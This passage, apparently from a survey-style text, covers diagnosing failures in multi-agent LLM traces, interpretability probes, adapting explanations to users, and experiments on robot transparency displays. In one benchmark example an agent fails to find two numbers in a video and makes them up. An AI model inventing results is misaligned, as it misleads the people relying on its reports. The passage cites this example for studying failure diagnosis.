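The model clearly helped somewhat to identify the agent. At identifying the step, the best method beat guessing by less than three percentage points, and reading the whole log at once did worse than guessing. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, the accuracy of all three methods fell to nearly zero.

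The totals might still help developers decide which agent to improve first, provided the model was not simply attributing errors to whichever agent appeared most often. All three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made the most decisive errors in the hand-built system.

Deshpande and colleagues' TRAIL benchmark tests whether a model can identify both the location and the type of each error in a trace. It contains 148 traces in which four annotators marked 841 errors, ranging from invented facts and misread tool results to repeated pointless calls and timeouts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the models tested in 2025, got both right 11% of the time.

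### Better results in 2026

Models have improved a great deal since then, but *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found that a range of models still did poorly on Who&When when simply asked for the failing step. Larger models were not reliably better. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters did worse on the short logs than one with 0.5 billion, and commercial models only modestly beat much smaller open ones on the long logs.

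Breaking up the trace seems to help more. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) divide a trace into spans, which are single units of activity such as one call to a model or a tool. They use GPT-5.4 to judge each span separately on questions such as whether the output follows the instructions. They also check each agent's work as a whole for problems that no single span reveals, such as repeating the same useless call.

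One of their examples shows why they want both span-by-span checks and checks on the whole agent. An agent had to find two numbers in a YouTube video, failed, and made them up. The span-by-span checks found a badly formatted tool call and the invented numbers, but missed the poor search and the repeated errors. The checks on the whole agent found those two problems but missed the formatting mistake.

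On TRAIL, the difference from giving GPT-5.4 the entire trace is striking:

| Type of trace | Whole trace at once | Span by span, with agent-level checks |
|---|---|---|
| Research questions | 14.6% | 61.6% |
| Software repairs | 1.4% | 63.8% |

These percentages are the share of reported errors that match an annotator's error in both place and type, so they don't count the errors a tool misses. A trace in TRAIL contains between five and six errors on average, and a tool that reported one of them correctly and missed the rest would score 100% on that trace. Madvil and colleagues, who work for Deepchecks, were also testing their own framework, and they used a language model to translate its verdicts into TRAIL's categories. Still, the same model with the same traces went from almost useless to right more often than wrong, which is a strong reason for a developer not to paste a whole trace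 into a chat window and ask what happened.

Filtering the trace also helps. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) narrows it to likely candidates but keeps enough context to show which errors followed from others. Its best combination identifies the right agent 72.3% of the time and the right step 50.0% of the time.

Long runs remain much harder to debug. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had people annotate 1,140 failed runs. The root cause came a median of 48 steps before the end, and more than 100 steps before the end in 28.4% of runs. The best of five existing methods found the exact step in 13.2% of runs, and the researchers' own method found it in 24.1%. They used only one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so a stronger one might do better.

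At 24% accuracy, an engineer who starts at the step the tool names would start in the wrong place about three times out of four. The suggestion is worth having if she can test it in a minute, but it can waste more time than it saves if she spends an hour defending a wrong first guess. She also may not need the exact step. On the hand-built system in Who&When, GPT-4o came within five steps of the right one 43% of the time when it read the whole log at once. In those cases, she could find the error by reading the named step and the five on either side, which is eleven steps in a run of 100.

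### How anyone knows the right step

All these scores compare a model's answer with a label, and the labels may be unreliable. Whether an error is decisive depends on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, which annotators usually don't test. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), which introduces the TrajErrBench benchmark, states that its annotators look for the earliest step that directly caused the failure, but judge this from the trace and do not have to run the corrected version. They also see suggestions from a language model first, to help them follow the trace, and this may bias their labels towards the mistakes that such models detect.

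Planting the error avoids the guesswork. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro starts with successful runs, inserts one controlled error and keeps only the cases in which the run then fails. The benchmark has 12,326 such cases. Like faults planted in a robot, though, these errors may not resemble those that arise naturally. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs in Who&When Pro still have several acceptable answers, which makes sense if a later agent had a fair chance to notice the planted error but let it through.

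*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) instead uses failures that occurred naturally. Its benchmark, Traverse, contains 1,423 runs from software engineering, computer use and science. People verified the first mistake in each failed run. The benchmark also includes 538 correct runs, so a tool that reports a mistake in every run loses points.

The benchmarks therefore ask for different things, and their scores are not comparable:

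| Benchmark | Runs | What counts as the right answer | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | Earliest decisive error | Experts reading the log |
| TRAIL | 148 | Every error, with its type | Annotators reading the trace |
| LongRCA Bench | 1,140 | Earliest decisive root cause | Annotators reading the trace |
| TrajErrBench | 486 | Earliest step that directly caused the failure | Annotators, with suggestions from models |
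| Traverse | 1,423 | First mistake | People verifying natural failures |
| Who&When Pro | 12,326 | The planted error | Known in advance |

The first mistake and the earliest decisive one can easily differ. If the manager had misspelt the resident's name at step 1 but every agent had still found the right prescription, the misspelling would be the first mistake but would not have caused the late dose. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* defends its choice by arguing that a long run typically goes wrong at a single step, and that the error then affects later steps. In such runs, the first mistake will usually also be the earliest decisive one.

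An engineer working on her own system can test a correction by running it, which most annotators do not do. She has to allow for chance, because a language model may respond differently each time to the same input. Suppose she changes step 1 so that the manager asks the reader to double-check the time, and the schedule comes out right. If the unchanged system would have got it right in half of all reruns, she has learned very little. She should run both versions from the same point, perhaps 20 times each, and compare how often each produces a correct schedule. For agents that send emails or spend money, she will also need an isolated copy of everything they can act on, so that the reruns have no real effects.

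### Looking inside the model

A language model that answers poorly when asked which step failed may still encode information about the mistake. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* therefore examines what models encode internally.

Researchers often look for such information with a probe, a small classifier they train on a network's internal numbers. CW-Net's concept classifier has a similar task, but the car's decision has to pass through it. An ordinary probe plays no part in the network's decisions, so it can find information that the network may never use.

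The care robot with a learned policy goes to charge at a higher battery reading when the corridor is crowded. An engineer might train a probe and find a pattern of activity in the network that gets stronger as the number of people nearby increases. This would suggest that the robot charges earlier because its network detects more people, but it wouldn't prove it. The pattern might track noise, since crowded corridors are also noisier, or it might have no effect on charging.

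To find out, she can give the network a crowded corridor, a battery reading of 23% and medicine due, which normally makes the robot charge. She then sets the pattern to the level it has in a quiet corridor and leaves everything else unchanged. If the decision changes to delivery, the pattern helps to cause the early charging. If the decision is still to charge, the pattern probably either just accompanies crowds or is only one of several routes by which they affect the decision. She should also change other patterns by the same amount, since a large enough disturbance anywhere in a network can alter what it does.

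Even if the result were clear, the pattern's name would still be the engineer's own interpretation. If she called it "crowd", the next engineer would take that as a fact about the robot. She could easily check whether the pattern responds to people or only to noise by playing the robot a recording of a noisy but empty corridor while its battery is at 23%.

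## Fitting explanations to the user's expertise

A recording of a noisy corridor may help an engineer understand the care robot's network, but a resident waiting for her pills only needs to know why they are late. The two explanations can differ in vocabulary, abstraction, length, timing and how much more detail each person can ask for, but both should be true.

### Matching complexity to the user

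Wallis and Shortliffe's *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* describes a program that adjusted its explanations by a fixed rule. The work first appeared in 1982 and grew out of MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on antibiotics. MYCIN could display the rule behind its advice, for example that the best treatment for a certain blood infection combines two drugs. The rule didn't include the fact that the drugs strengthen each other. Specialists already knew this, but a student might not and could need a longer explanation.

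The new prototype stored medical knowledge as chains of causes. Whoever built the chain gave each concept a score for complexity and another for importance. The user rated her own expertise, $E$, from 1 to 10, and the program set a detail level, $D$, two points higher. A concept with complexity $c$ and importance $i$ appeared in the explanation if

$$E\le c\le D\quad\text{or}\quad i\ge E+2.$$

The program always included the concepts at both ends of the chain. When it skipped one in the middle, it linked the concepts on either side with a broader statement, so "A causes B" and "B causes C" became "A causes C".

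Wallis and Shortliffe use the example of how hyperparathyroidism, a hormone disorder, causes kidney stones. The table lists the chain from cause to effect. The columns for expertise 3 and 6 match their sample dialogues, and the last column shows the result of applying their rule to the same question.

| Concept | Complexity | Importance | Expertise 3 | Expertise 3, more detail | Expertise 6 | Expertise 7 |
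|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparathyroidism | 3 | 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Raised cyclic AMP | 9 | 1 | No | No | No | Yes |
| More active osteoclasts (cells that break down bone) | 8 | 1 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hypercalcemia (too much calcium in the blood) | 3 | 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| More calcium in the urine | 7 | 4 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
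| Calcium-based stones | 2 | 3 | No | No | No | No |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

At expertise 6, hypercalcemia is too simple to be included for its complexity, but its importance score is high enough to include it. At expertise 7, it would need an importance of 9, so it is left out. A doctor who rated herself 7 instead of 6 would get an explanation that goes from bone cells to urine without mentioning blood. Asking for more detail wouldn't help, because that raises only the upper limit on complexity, so she would have to lower her expertise rating.

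The link between two concepts can also be complex. If a complicated rule connected two simple concepts, the program added a short text explaining the mechanism. When several lines of reasoning led to one conclusion, it could list the causes first and show the separate paths on request.

The short answers convey less of the program's uncertainty. In the chain above, the link from urinary calcium to calcium-based stones has a certainty of only 0.5 out of 1. Yet the sample explanation for a beginner is "Renal stones are caused by hypercalcemia", which a student could take to mean that hypercalcemia always causes stones or is their only cause. "Hypercalcemia can cause kidney stones" would be just as easy to read and closer to what the program stored.

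Wallis and Shortliffe show that a program can vary an explanation by rule, but they report no trial with doctors or students that would show whether the variations helped.

### Telling four people about one late dose

At 7:59 one morning, the care robot's battery reading falls from 80% to 15%. The battery itself is still at about 80%. Medicine falls due at 8:00, and the robot stays in its dock to charge. Four people might receive these explanations:

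| Person | Explanation | When she needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Resident | "Your medicine is late. My battery seems low, so I am charging. Please ask a nurse for it." | At 8:00 |
| Nurse | "Medicine is due, but my battery sensor reads 15%. Under 20%, I charge before I deliver. Nobody has checked the reading." | At 8:00 |
| Maintenance engineer | "The reading fell from 80% to 15% between two checks at 7:59. The charging rule has applied at every check since." | Before she chooses a repair |
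| Investigator | The full log, the rules in force that day, the engineer's measurements, and the records of who ranked charging above medicine and why | After the event, with the evidence preserved |

"My battery sensor read 15%" is simple and true, and only one word longer than "My battery was low," which would be false. If a resident doesn't know what a sensor is, "My battery seems low" avoids the technical term without presenting the reading as fact.

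A true explanation can still mislead people. A nurse who hears "My battery sensor read 15%" will probably assume the battery is low, so her version adds that nobody has checked the reading.

Setchi, Dehkordi and Khan (2020), in *Explainable Robotics in Human-Robot Interactions*, imagine a robot that gives different people different explanations. The robot helps a person with dementia, who is speaking unclearly one morning before a family visit. It notices dentures on the table and says slowly, "You need your dentures to talk with your family." It can give a caregiver a longer explanation of five short sentences, adding that the person looked well and that the dentures were the person's own.

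In this scenario, the robot has also considered other causes, including a stroke, and found none convincing, partly because the person is smiling and looks healthy. Neither explanation mentions this. The caregiver is best placed to check for a stroke, yet even her longer explanation omits the information she most needs. Somebody has to work out what each group might do with an explanation, as well as how long it should be.

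Even a well-chosen explanation will leave some people with questions. *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence* (2020) cites a 1983 BBC interview in which the physicist Richard Feynman was asked why magnets repel each other. He replied that a proper answer depended on the interviewer's background, and that any answer could lead to further questions. The nurse might ask why charging comes before medicine, and the explanation should give her a way to do so.

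### What office workers understood and forgot

Designers often have to guess how much a non-technical user can follow. Tullio, Dey and colleagues (2007), in *How it Works*, studied this over six weeks in a university's human resources department. They installed screens outside four managers' offices to show, with a colour between red and green, whether each manager was free to talk. A statistical model, trained on the manager's own reports from the previous three months, chose the colour from signals such as sound and computer activity.

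In repeated interviews, eight employees under these managers described how they thought the system worked. None knew anything about programming or machine learning. In one of the two groups, the screens also listed up to three signals contributing most to the current estimate.

| How the employee thought it worked | Employees |
|---|---|
| It compared current activity with averages from the past | 3 |
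| It recognised the manager's activity and looked it up in a ranked list | 2 |
| It followed a simple set of yes-or-no rules | 2 |
| The manager set the colour by hand | 1 |

The employees in the top row understood the main idea, that the system used past data and statistics. One of the others essentially described a decision tree. Evidently, people could think in these terms without technical training.

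But the structure of their accounts changed surprisingly little. The employee who believed the manager controlled the screen manually continued to believe this throughout the study. When the screen was red but the manager was available, the employee assumed the manager hadn't yet pressed the key to change it. This employee's screen listed the signals behind each estimate, but the employee thought the list was the manager's justification for her choice.

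People also forgot most of what they learned from the lists. They nearly always failed to mention a new signal the week after learning of it from the screen, though sound was the main exception. The lists did not significantly change how many signals people identified correctly.

In this research, employees named about two correct signals at both the start and the end, but they dropped many wrong ones, so their beliefs became more accurate overall. Theodorou and colleagues therefore overstate the findings when they cite them as evidence that non-technical users neither understand nor retain information about technical inputs such as sensors. Some corrections were lucky, as when one person ruled out cameras for being "too Big Brother". Another person wrongly ruled out sound because a conversation in the office hadn't changed the colour.

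The study is small, and its system could not tell whether a manager was in the office, which may have confused people. But the study gives designers a reason to explain how inputs combine as well as what they are. A nurse could see the care robot's distance, battery reading and clock signal every morning and still not learn that it puts charging before medicine. Telling her this in one sentence would help her predict what the robot will do whenever both are needed.

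Other research suggests that people can learn such structure. Kulesza, Stumpf, Burnett and Kwan found that people given structural knowledge of a music recommender quickly built sound mental models of its reasoning. A music recommender is a different kind of system, so the comparison with the office screens is loose.

### Comparing experts with novices

*Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) proposes giving the same explanation to related groups, such as engineers and ordinary passengers of self-driving cars. The idea came from a case study in which people's backgrounds seemed to affect how confident they were in an explanation and how understandable they found it.

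In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) compared how people with and without a background in AI perceived several types of explanation. They measured these perceptions along five dimensions and studied the reasons behind them. Both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers. According to Hecate He (2021), who reported on an earlier version, both groups also found uses for the explanations that the designers had not intended, though the uses differed. Both liked human-like explanations but had different requirements for what counted as human-like.

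The finding about numbers suggests that raw figures may not be safe to give even to experts. An engineer who reads "15%" also needs to know where the number came from, how it has changed and whether anybody has checked it. Winfield and colleagues also warn that explanations can make people overconfident, and cite a study in which tools for explaining a model had this effect.

Perceptions and preferences are a weak basis for deciding what to tell each group because, like scores on the TOROS questionnaire, they don't show whether anyone understood the system. *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) cites earlier evidence that gender and education affect which explanations people prefer and how much they trust a system, but describes knowledge of such links as limited. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) examines how explanations written by language models affect perceived understanding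 and perceived trust.

In *Explaining Agent Behavior* (2006), Taylor, Knudsen and Holt asked six software testers and six knowledge engineers to check a simulated fighter pilot. The knowledge engineers had extensive experience of programming such agents, and the testers had none. Everyone read a description of the correct behaviour and then watched three recorded missions. In one the agent behaved correctly, in another it chose the wrong missile, and in the third it began its interception too early. Half of each group could see the agent's goals and ask for explanations.

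The two groups performed similarly. Taylor and colleagues attribute this to an easy task, similar backgrounds and clear instructions. If they are right, a good description of what the system should do can make up for some lack of expertise. But only three people from each group used each version of the display, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

The study also lacked the most interesting comparison, because no subject matter experts were available. Taylor and colleagues use this term for a further group of people, who know the task but typically have no experience of software or agent programming. In a nursing home, these experts would be the nurses, who would recognise at once that insulin should not wait behind a routine charge, even if they had never seen the program.

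### The robot and its job

Theodorou and colleagues suggest that the right level of abstraction depends on the robot's type and purpose as well as on the user. They expect developers to want low-level information and most other users to prefer an overview, such as a progress bar instead of a list of actions. For the care robot, the overview might be "Charging before delivery", while the developer would see each check of the battery reading.

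Explanations of a group of robots generally need to be more abstract than explanations of one robot, because nobody can follow every sensor in a swarm. Theodorou and colleagues suggest showing the group as a single entity, with averages. This is risky when one robot's failure matters. If nineteen care robots reported 80% and one reported 15%, the average would be 76.75%, which looks healthy even though one resident's medicine is late. The overview should also include the lowest reading and the number of late doses.

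As for purpose, they contrast a military robot, which probably has a professional operator and needs to display and record as much as possible, with a robotic receptionist, whose users may prefer a simplified account. The care robot falls between these cases. Most of its users are not technicians, but its mistakes can harm them, so it needs both a simple display and a detailed log.

The three factors are a hypothesis about what people will need, and Theodorou and colleagues did not test it.

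### Levels of transparency in P7001

The P7001 draft, whose definition of transparency requires information to be meaningful to its recipient, turns differences between users into requirements. It sets levels from 0 to 5 for each of five groups. End users and the wider public count as non-experts, and the other three groups as experts:

- **End users** need to know what the system is doing and why, so that they can predict it and trust it to the right extent.
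- **The public and bystanders** need to know that they are dealing with a machine and, at higher levels, what data it collects about them.
- **Safety certifiers** need evidence of how the manufacturer verified and validated the system. Higher levels may require source code and, for learning systems, details of the training data.
- **Accident investigators** need a record of what happened and, ideally, of the system's decisions beforehand.
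- **Lawyers and expert witnesses** draw on the information for the other groups, and may also need evidence about how the company manages quality and assesses ethical risks.

Winfield and colleagues give shortened versions of the requirements for two of these groups, as they apply to robots:

| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual describing how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records and replays the situation around the robot |
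| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs |
| 3 | An answer to "Why did you just do that?" | The log follows an existing standard and includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | An answer to "What would you do if…?" | The log also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Investigators also get tools to visualise the log |

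The investigators' levels are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 must also meet the three levels below it. This makes sense because investigators can do little with the reason for a decision unless they also know the decision and the inputs that led to it.

A robot can meet a higher level for users without meeting the ones below it, because the users' levels describe different ways of explaining a robot and one can replace another. A manufacturer might provide an interactive simulation instead of a written manual, or offer both. If the care robot met only level 4, a nurse could ask what it would do if medicine were due and the battery reading were low. It would answer that it would charge, but she would still not know whether that had happened at 8:00. An assessment therefore has to list every level that a robot meets for its users.

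A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for only one of the five groups. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that simply calling a system "compliant" would be misleading, and they want assessments to report each group separately.

The two worked examples are fictional products. RoboTED, the talking teddy bear, is assessed as if it already existed. The other is a cleaning robot for hospitals, clinics and care homes. Its maker, nextVac, uses the draft to decide what the robot will need before designing it.

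| Group | Levels RoboTED meets | Levels nextVac requires |
|---|---|---|
| End users | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| The public and bystanders | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | 3 |
| Accident investigators | 2 | 3 |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | 4 |

The manual for RoboTED, a robot bear, warns parents about risks such as a child becoming addicted to it, and explains how to reduce them. An online visual guide is for both parents and children, whom the draft puts in one group despite their very different levels of understanding. The bear announces that it is a robot whenever someone switches it on or it wakes from sleep. Its level 2 rating for investigators depends on the assessment's assumption that its makers have added a data recorder, as an earlier risk assessment recommended.

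The nextVac specification gives reasons for leaving levels out. The robot won't answer users' "why" or "what if" questions, because it will have only a few behaviours and will indicate them with lights and sounds. Its log will record decisions but not the reasons for them, because the robot has few behaviours and doesn't learn.

The care robot also has few behaviours, but the argument works for only one of its audiences. An investigator who has the inputs, the decisions and the four written rules can work out the reasons herself. A nurse who sees only a light marked "Charging" can't tell that medicine is due and that the robot has put charging first. Late cleaning is usually a smaller problem than late insulin, so nextVac's choice may be reasonable for its own product, but an answer to "Why did you just do that?" would be worth providing for the care robot.

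### Guessing the user's level or letting her choose

The people in these groups do not fit on a single scale of expertise. A nurse may know a great deal about insulin and nothing about sensors, while an engineer may know sensors well and nothing about insulin. If both entered 7 on Wallis and Shortliffe's scale, the program would treat them alike. It might leave out the explanation of a battery reading that the nurse needs, or not tell the engineer that a forty-minute delay could harm a resident.

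Wallis and Shortliffe recognised this problem. They suggested separate ratings of the user's expertise in different parts of a subject, which a program could update as it learned what the user knew. If the user asked about something the program had assumed she knew, it should correct its estimate before answering. Their experiments concentrated on a single rating and left most of these ideas for later work.

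A rating also depends on how well people judge themselves. Users who rate themselves too low get some basic steps they don't need and may miss the advanced ones until they ask. If they rate themselves too high, they can lose the central step, as the doctor at level 7 did, without any sign that it is missing. It may be safer to ask users what they are trying to do. A nurse can reliably say that she wants to get medicine to a resident, even if she doesn't know whether to rate herself a 3 or a 6.

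Software could instead infer a person's level from her job or the words she uses. This saves her effort, but a wrong guess is hard to detect. She can skip part of an explanation that is too long, but she can't ask for a warning she doesn't know exists. If the software classified the order of the rules as unnecessary detail for nurses, for example, it would withhold the bad ranking from the people most likely to object to it.

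Users may not choose a level of detail even when they can. In MYCIN, a user who wanted a summary had to type "WHY" followed by a number to set the level. Wallis and Shortliffe found that people seldom used this feature, and they would have preferred the system to choose. But users had to remember the command and guess which number they wanted, so its lack of use is only weak evidence that they would ignore a simpler control, such as a button marked "More".

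Theodorou and colleagues recommend both preset and flexible settings. The care robot could start with a preset for each role and put "More" and "Simpler" beside every explanation. "Simpler" would have to add basic steps that the explanation left out, which "More detail" could not do in Wallis and Shortliffe's program. No setting should hide that medicine is late.

The manufacturer could then count how often people changed the preset. If most nurses pressed "More" whenever the robot stayed in its dock, the first message would be too short for them. A low count would be harder to interpret, because the nurses might be satisfied or might not have noticed the button.

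## Experiments on whether people understand systems better and catch more errors

A nurse could press "More" every time the care robot stays in its dock and still not know why it is there. To learn whether an explanation helps, researchers have to test the people who receive it. They can test at least four things, which studies often merge:

| Outcome | A test with the care robot |
|---|---|
| Feeling informed | Ask a nurse whether she understands what the robot is doing |
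| Predicting behaviour | Ask her what it will do if medicine is due and the battery reads 15% |
| Relying appropriately | See whether she takes the medicine herself when the robot isn't coming, and leaves it to the robot when it is |
| Finding a fault | Plant a fault and ask an engineer to identify it |

Someone can feel informed about a robot, predict what it will do and respond sensibly, yet still misdiagnose its fault. Suppose a robot's battery is at 80%, but its sensor reads 15% and its screen shows "Charging: battery low". A nurse who reads the screen feels informed, correctly predicts that the robot will stay in its dock, and sensibly delivers the medicine herself. But if an engineer asks her what is wrong with the robot, she will say its battery is low, when the fault is in the sensor.

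### Watching R5 with and without its plan

The University of Bath tested its ABOD3 display on people who had no training with R5, the small tracked robot. *Improving Robot Transparency* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2017) describes two experiments. In the first, 45 people watched a five-minute video of R5 moving around a pen and interacting with a researcher. For 23 of them, the video included the display, which highlighted R5's drives as the planner used them. The researchers did not explain the display to anyone. They matched the two groups for gender and number of programmers.

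Everyone then wrote down what they thought R5's task was, why its lights flashed and what the person in the video was doing. One researcher, who didn't know which group each answer came from, marked each of the three answers from 0 to 2, for a maximum score of 6.

The second experiment took place over three days at a science centre in Bristol, where 55 adults watched the robot itself for at least three minutes. A large monitor at the front of the pen showed the display during some periods and was off during others.

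| | Video only | Video and display | Robot only | Robot and display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 22 | 23 | 28 | 27 |
| Average accuracy, out of 6 | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood R5's objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said R5 was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Average rating of R5's intelligence, from 1 to 5 | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

The display nearly doubled accuracy in both experiments. If it had no effect, differences this large would turn up less than 1% of the time. A common measure of effect size, Cohen's $d$, divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of scores within the groups. For the video experiment,

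$$d=\frac{3.39-1.86}{1.79}\approx 0.86,$$

and for the in-person experiment it is about 0.92. Researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. Wortham and colleagues gave 0.53 when they first reported the video experiment in 2016, but the averages and standard deviations in the same report produce the higher figure.

The in-person groups were less evenly matched. People who saw the display were eight years younger on average, and more of them had a degree in science, technology, engineering or maths (9 of 27, compared with 5 of 28). The results of the carefully matched video groups differed by almost as much, so age and education probably don't explain the difference.

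A bigger worry is that the score measures only how well participants could describe R5's behaviour. They did not have to predict what it would do next, which is a similar but harder task. The display also labelled each drive, so someone who read "Detect Human" on the screen could write that R5 was looking for people without having followed any of its decisions. A third group with a printed list of the drives would have shown how much of the benefit came from the labels and how much from seeing the drives light up.

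On video, the display raised accuracy but hardly changed the share of people who said they understood R5's objective. Even without the display, 15 of 22 viewers said they understood it, although their group earned less than a third of the available marks. Asking the video viewers only whether they understood would therefore have missed the display's benefit. In person, the display raised both accuracy and the share of people who said they understood.

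People can also miss what a display shows them. ABOD3 highlighted R5's Sleep drive each time the robot stood still with its lights off, but when the 23 people who saw this on video were asked why R5 stopped, only one gave sleep as the reason. This was partly because some people thought the question referred to the short pauses in which R5 scans its surroundings. The researchers left the question out of the scores and, for the in-person experiment, reworded it to mention the lights going out. Six people in that experiment answered correctly.

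### The impression that R5 was thinking

Wortham and colleagues expected that people who saw how R5 worked would be less inclined to describe it in human terms. Among people who watched R5 on video, those who saw the display understood it better, but 65% of them said it was thinking, compared with 36% of those without the display. The group with the display did not rate R5 as more intelligent than the other group did.

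The researchers suggest that people regard moving around a room as easy, so the number of steps involved surprised the viewers. The viewers may instead have been using the word "thinking" loosely. The display shows a program choosing between six drives, and a person might reasonably call that thinking without believing that R5 has a mind.

The finding may also be due to chance. Its p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the display had no effect, was 0.050, at the usual limit, and the researchers had asked several other questions that could have produced a surprising result. The difference shrank to ten percentage points in person, where chance could easily account for it. And because the comparison is between groups, it doesn't show that the individuals who understood R5 best were the ones who thought it was thinking.

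### A talking robot and a bee costume

In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers (2017) had the robot speak its decisions aloud, because a screen is impractical in some places. This improved people's understanding significantly, by about as much as the display did. Their emotional response to the robot did not change significantly.

Spoken reports would suit a nurse whose hands are full, but the care robot checks its rules too often to announce every result. It could speak only when its choice changes, but a nurse who walked in at 8:05, after the robot had decided to charge, would not hear about that decision.

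Speech seems to have a strong effect on how informed people feel. Wortham's 2018 doctoral thesis, *Using Other Minds*, found that people who watched a talking robot on video were much more confident that they understood its behaviour. He wonders whether talking robots might deceive us more easily than silent ones. The concern is reasonable, because a care robot with a faulty sensor would sound just as confident saying "My battery is low" as one with a working sensor.

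Wortham also tried covering the robot with a simple bee-like shell. People found the covered robot more intelligent and likeable, although it behaved almost identically. They described it more accurately, perhaps because they looked at it more closely. But the shell drew their attention away from the transparency measures, which then helped less. A manufacturer that tests a display on a bare prototype could therefore overestimate how much it will help on the finished product.

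In none of the thesis's experiments did average accuracy exceed 59%, which is what 3.52 out of 6 comes to.

### The same robot through a phone

Rotsidis, Theodorou and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, tested ABOD3-AR, the phone version of the display, with 45 people over five days. All of them watched R5 in its pen for at least three minutes, and about half did so with the app. The paper's text and tables disagree about which group had the app. The tables match the rest of the discussion, and by their account the results were:

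| | Without the app | With the app | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead (1) to alive (5) | 2.39 | 3.27 | 0.01 |
| Stagnant (1) to lively (5) | 3.30 | 4.14 | 0.02 |
| Unfriendly (1) to friendly (5) | 3.17 | 3.77 | 0.041 |
| Would trust a robot like this at home | 11 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 0.038 |
| Said R5 was thinking | 11 of 21 | 10 of 20 | 0.88 |

The app had no effect on whether people said R5 was thinking, which is another reason to doubt the earlier surprise.

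The evidence for a difference in trust is also weaker than it looks. Fisher's exact test, which is more cautious with groups this small, gives a p-value of about 0.08 for the same answers. The researchers also compared the groups on eleven rating scales and several yes-or-no questions, so one or two differences might well have appeared by chance.

Even if the increase in trust is real, it doesn't show that people relied on R5 appropriately. R5 had no job in anyone's home, and nobody saw it succeed or fail at one, so there was no right amount of trust for people to reach. Rotsidis and colleagues suggest that the app reassured people about privacy by letting them see that R5 had no recording equipment, but one app user wrote that R5 was "Occasionally taking pictures".

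That answer is one of a few that the researchers picked at random and printed. Unlike in the earlier Bath studies, the researchers did not score the written answers for accuracy, so they had little evidence for their conclusion that the app improved people's understanding. They noticed that several people without the app called the robot "he" and that nobody with the app did.

The 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues provides better evidence on reliance. Participants decided whether to trust software that recognised patterns in images. According to Rotsidis and colleagues, seeing the likely accuracy of the software's prediction for each image was enough for people to adjust their trust as they went along. A nurse deciding whether to wait for the care robot might similarly get more from "8 in 10 chance of arriving by 8:15" than from a live view of its drives. Participants in the 2003 study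 who were also told why the software might make mistakes trusted it and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

### Teaching a simulated robot

People in the Bath experiments only watched. Hindemith, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2021), in *Improving HRI Through Robot Architecture Transparency*, gave 81 people a job to do with a simulated robot. They had 30 minutes to teach it where three areas of an apartment were. To teach it an area, a participant had to:

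1. move a figure on the screen to where the robot could see it;
2. type a command that made the robot follow;
3. lead it to the right place;
4. type a second command to say that they had arrived.

The robot's program consisted of behaviours, each with an action and the conditions that had to hold before the robot could perform it. Everyone watched a video of about eight minutes on how this worked and had a diagram of the program on screen. For half the participants the diagram was live. It showed satisfied conditions in green and unsatisfied ones in red, and enlarged the behaviour that the robot was carrying out. Separately, half the participants built the program themselves beforehand in a guided visual editor, while the others watched a video of the finished version. This produced four groups:

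| Group | People | Taught all three areas | Score on questions about behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | 65% | 35% |
| Live display | 21 | 81% | 45% |
| Programming | 20 | 60% | 70% |
| Both | 20 | 60% | 57.5% |

These figures are from the 2021 preprint. The *International Journal of Social Robotics* published the study in 2025, and the published figures may differ.

Programming taught people more about the robot, raising their scores on the whole knowledge test ($d$ of about 0.63), but did not make them better at the task. The live display did not measurably improve knowledge. The group that had only the display did best at the task (17 of 21 people, against 13 of 20 in the group with neither programming nor the display), but this difference may be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, $p$ of about 0.3).

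Hindemith and colleagues suspect that their questions failed to measure what people learned from the display, which is possible. Each multiple-choice question had three options, so guessing would score 33% on average, and the group with neither form of help averaged only 39%. Evidently, either most of that group learned little from the video or the questions measured their learning poorly.

Hindemith and colleagues also suggest that programming overloaded people, which would explain why the display didn't help those who also programmed. But a simpler explanation, which fits their logs, is that some people ran out of time. Eighteen people failed to teach the robot even one area, and 14 of them were in the programming groups. They attribute this to people taking too long over the programming or never finishing it. These people weren't necessarily overloaded, and a longer time limit might have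 removed the problem.

People who completed the task scored higher on the knowledge test, and the researchers conclude from this that knowing how the robot works makes people better at using it. However, everyone took the test after the task, and people who got the robot working had seen more of its behaviours in action, so their success may have given them the knowledge. In the more informative comparison, between randomly assigned groups, the group that gained the most knowledge did no better at the task.

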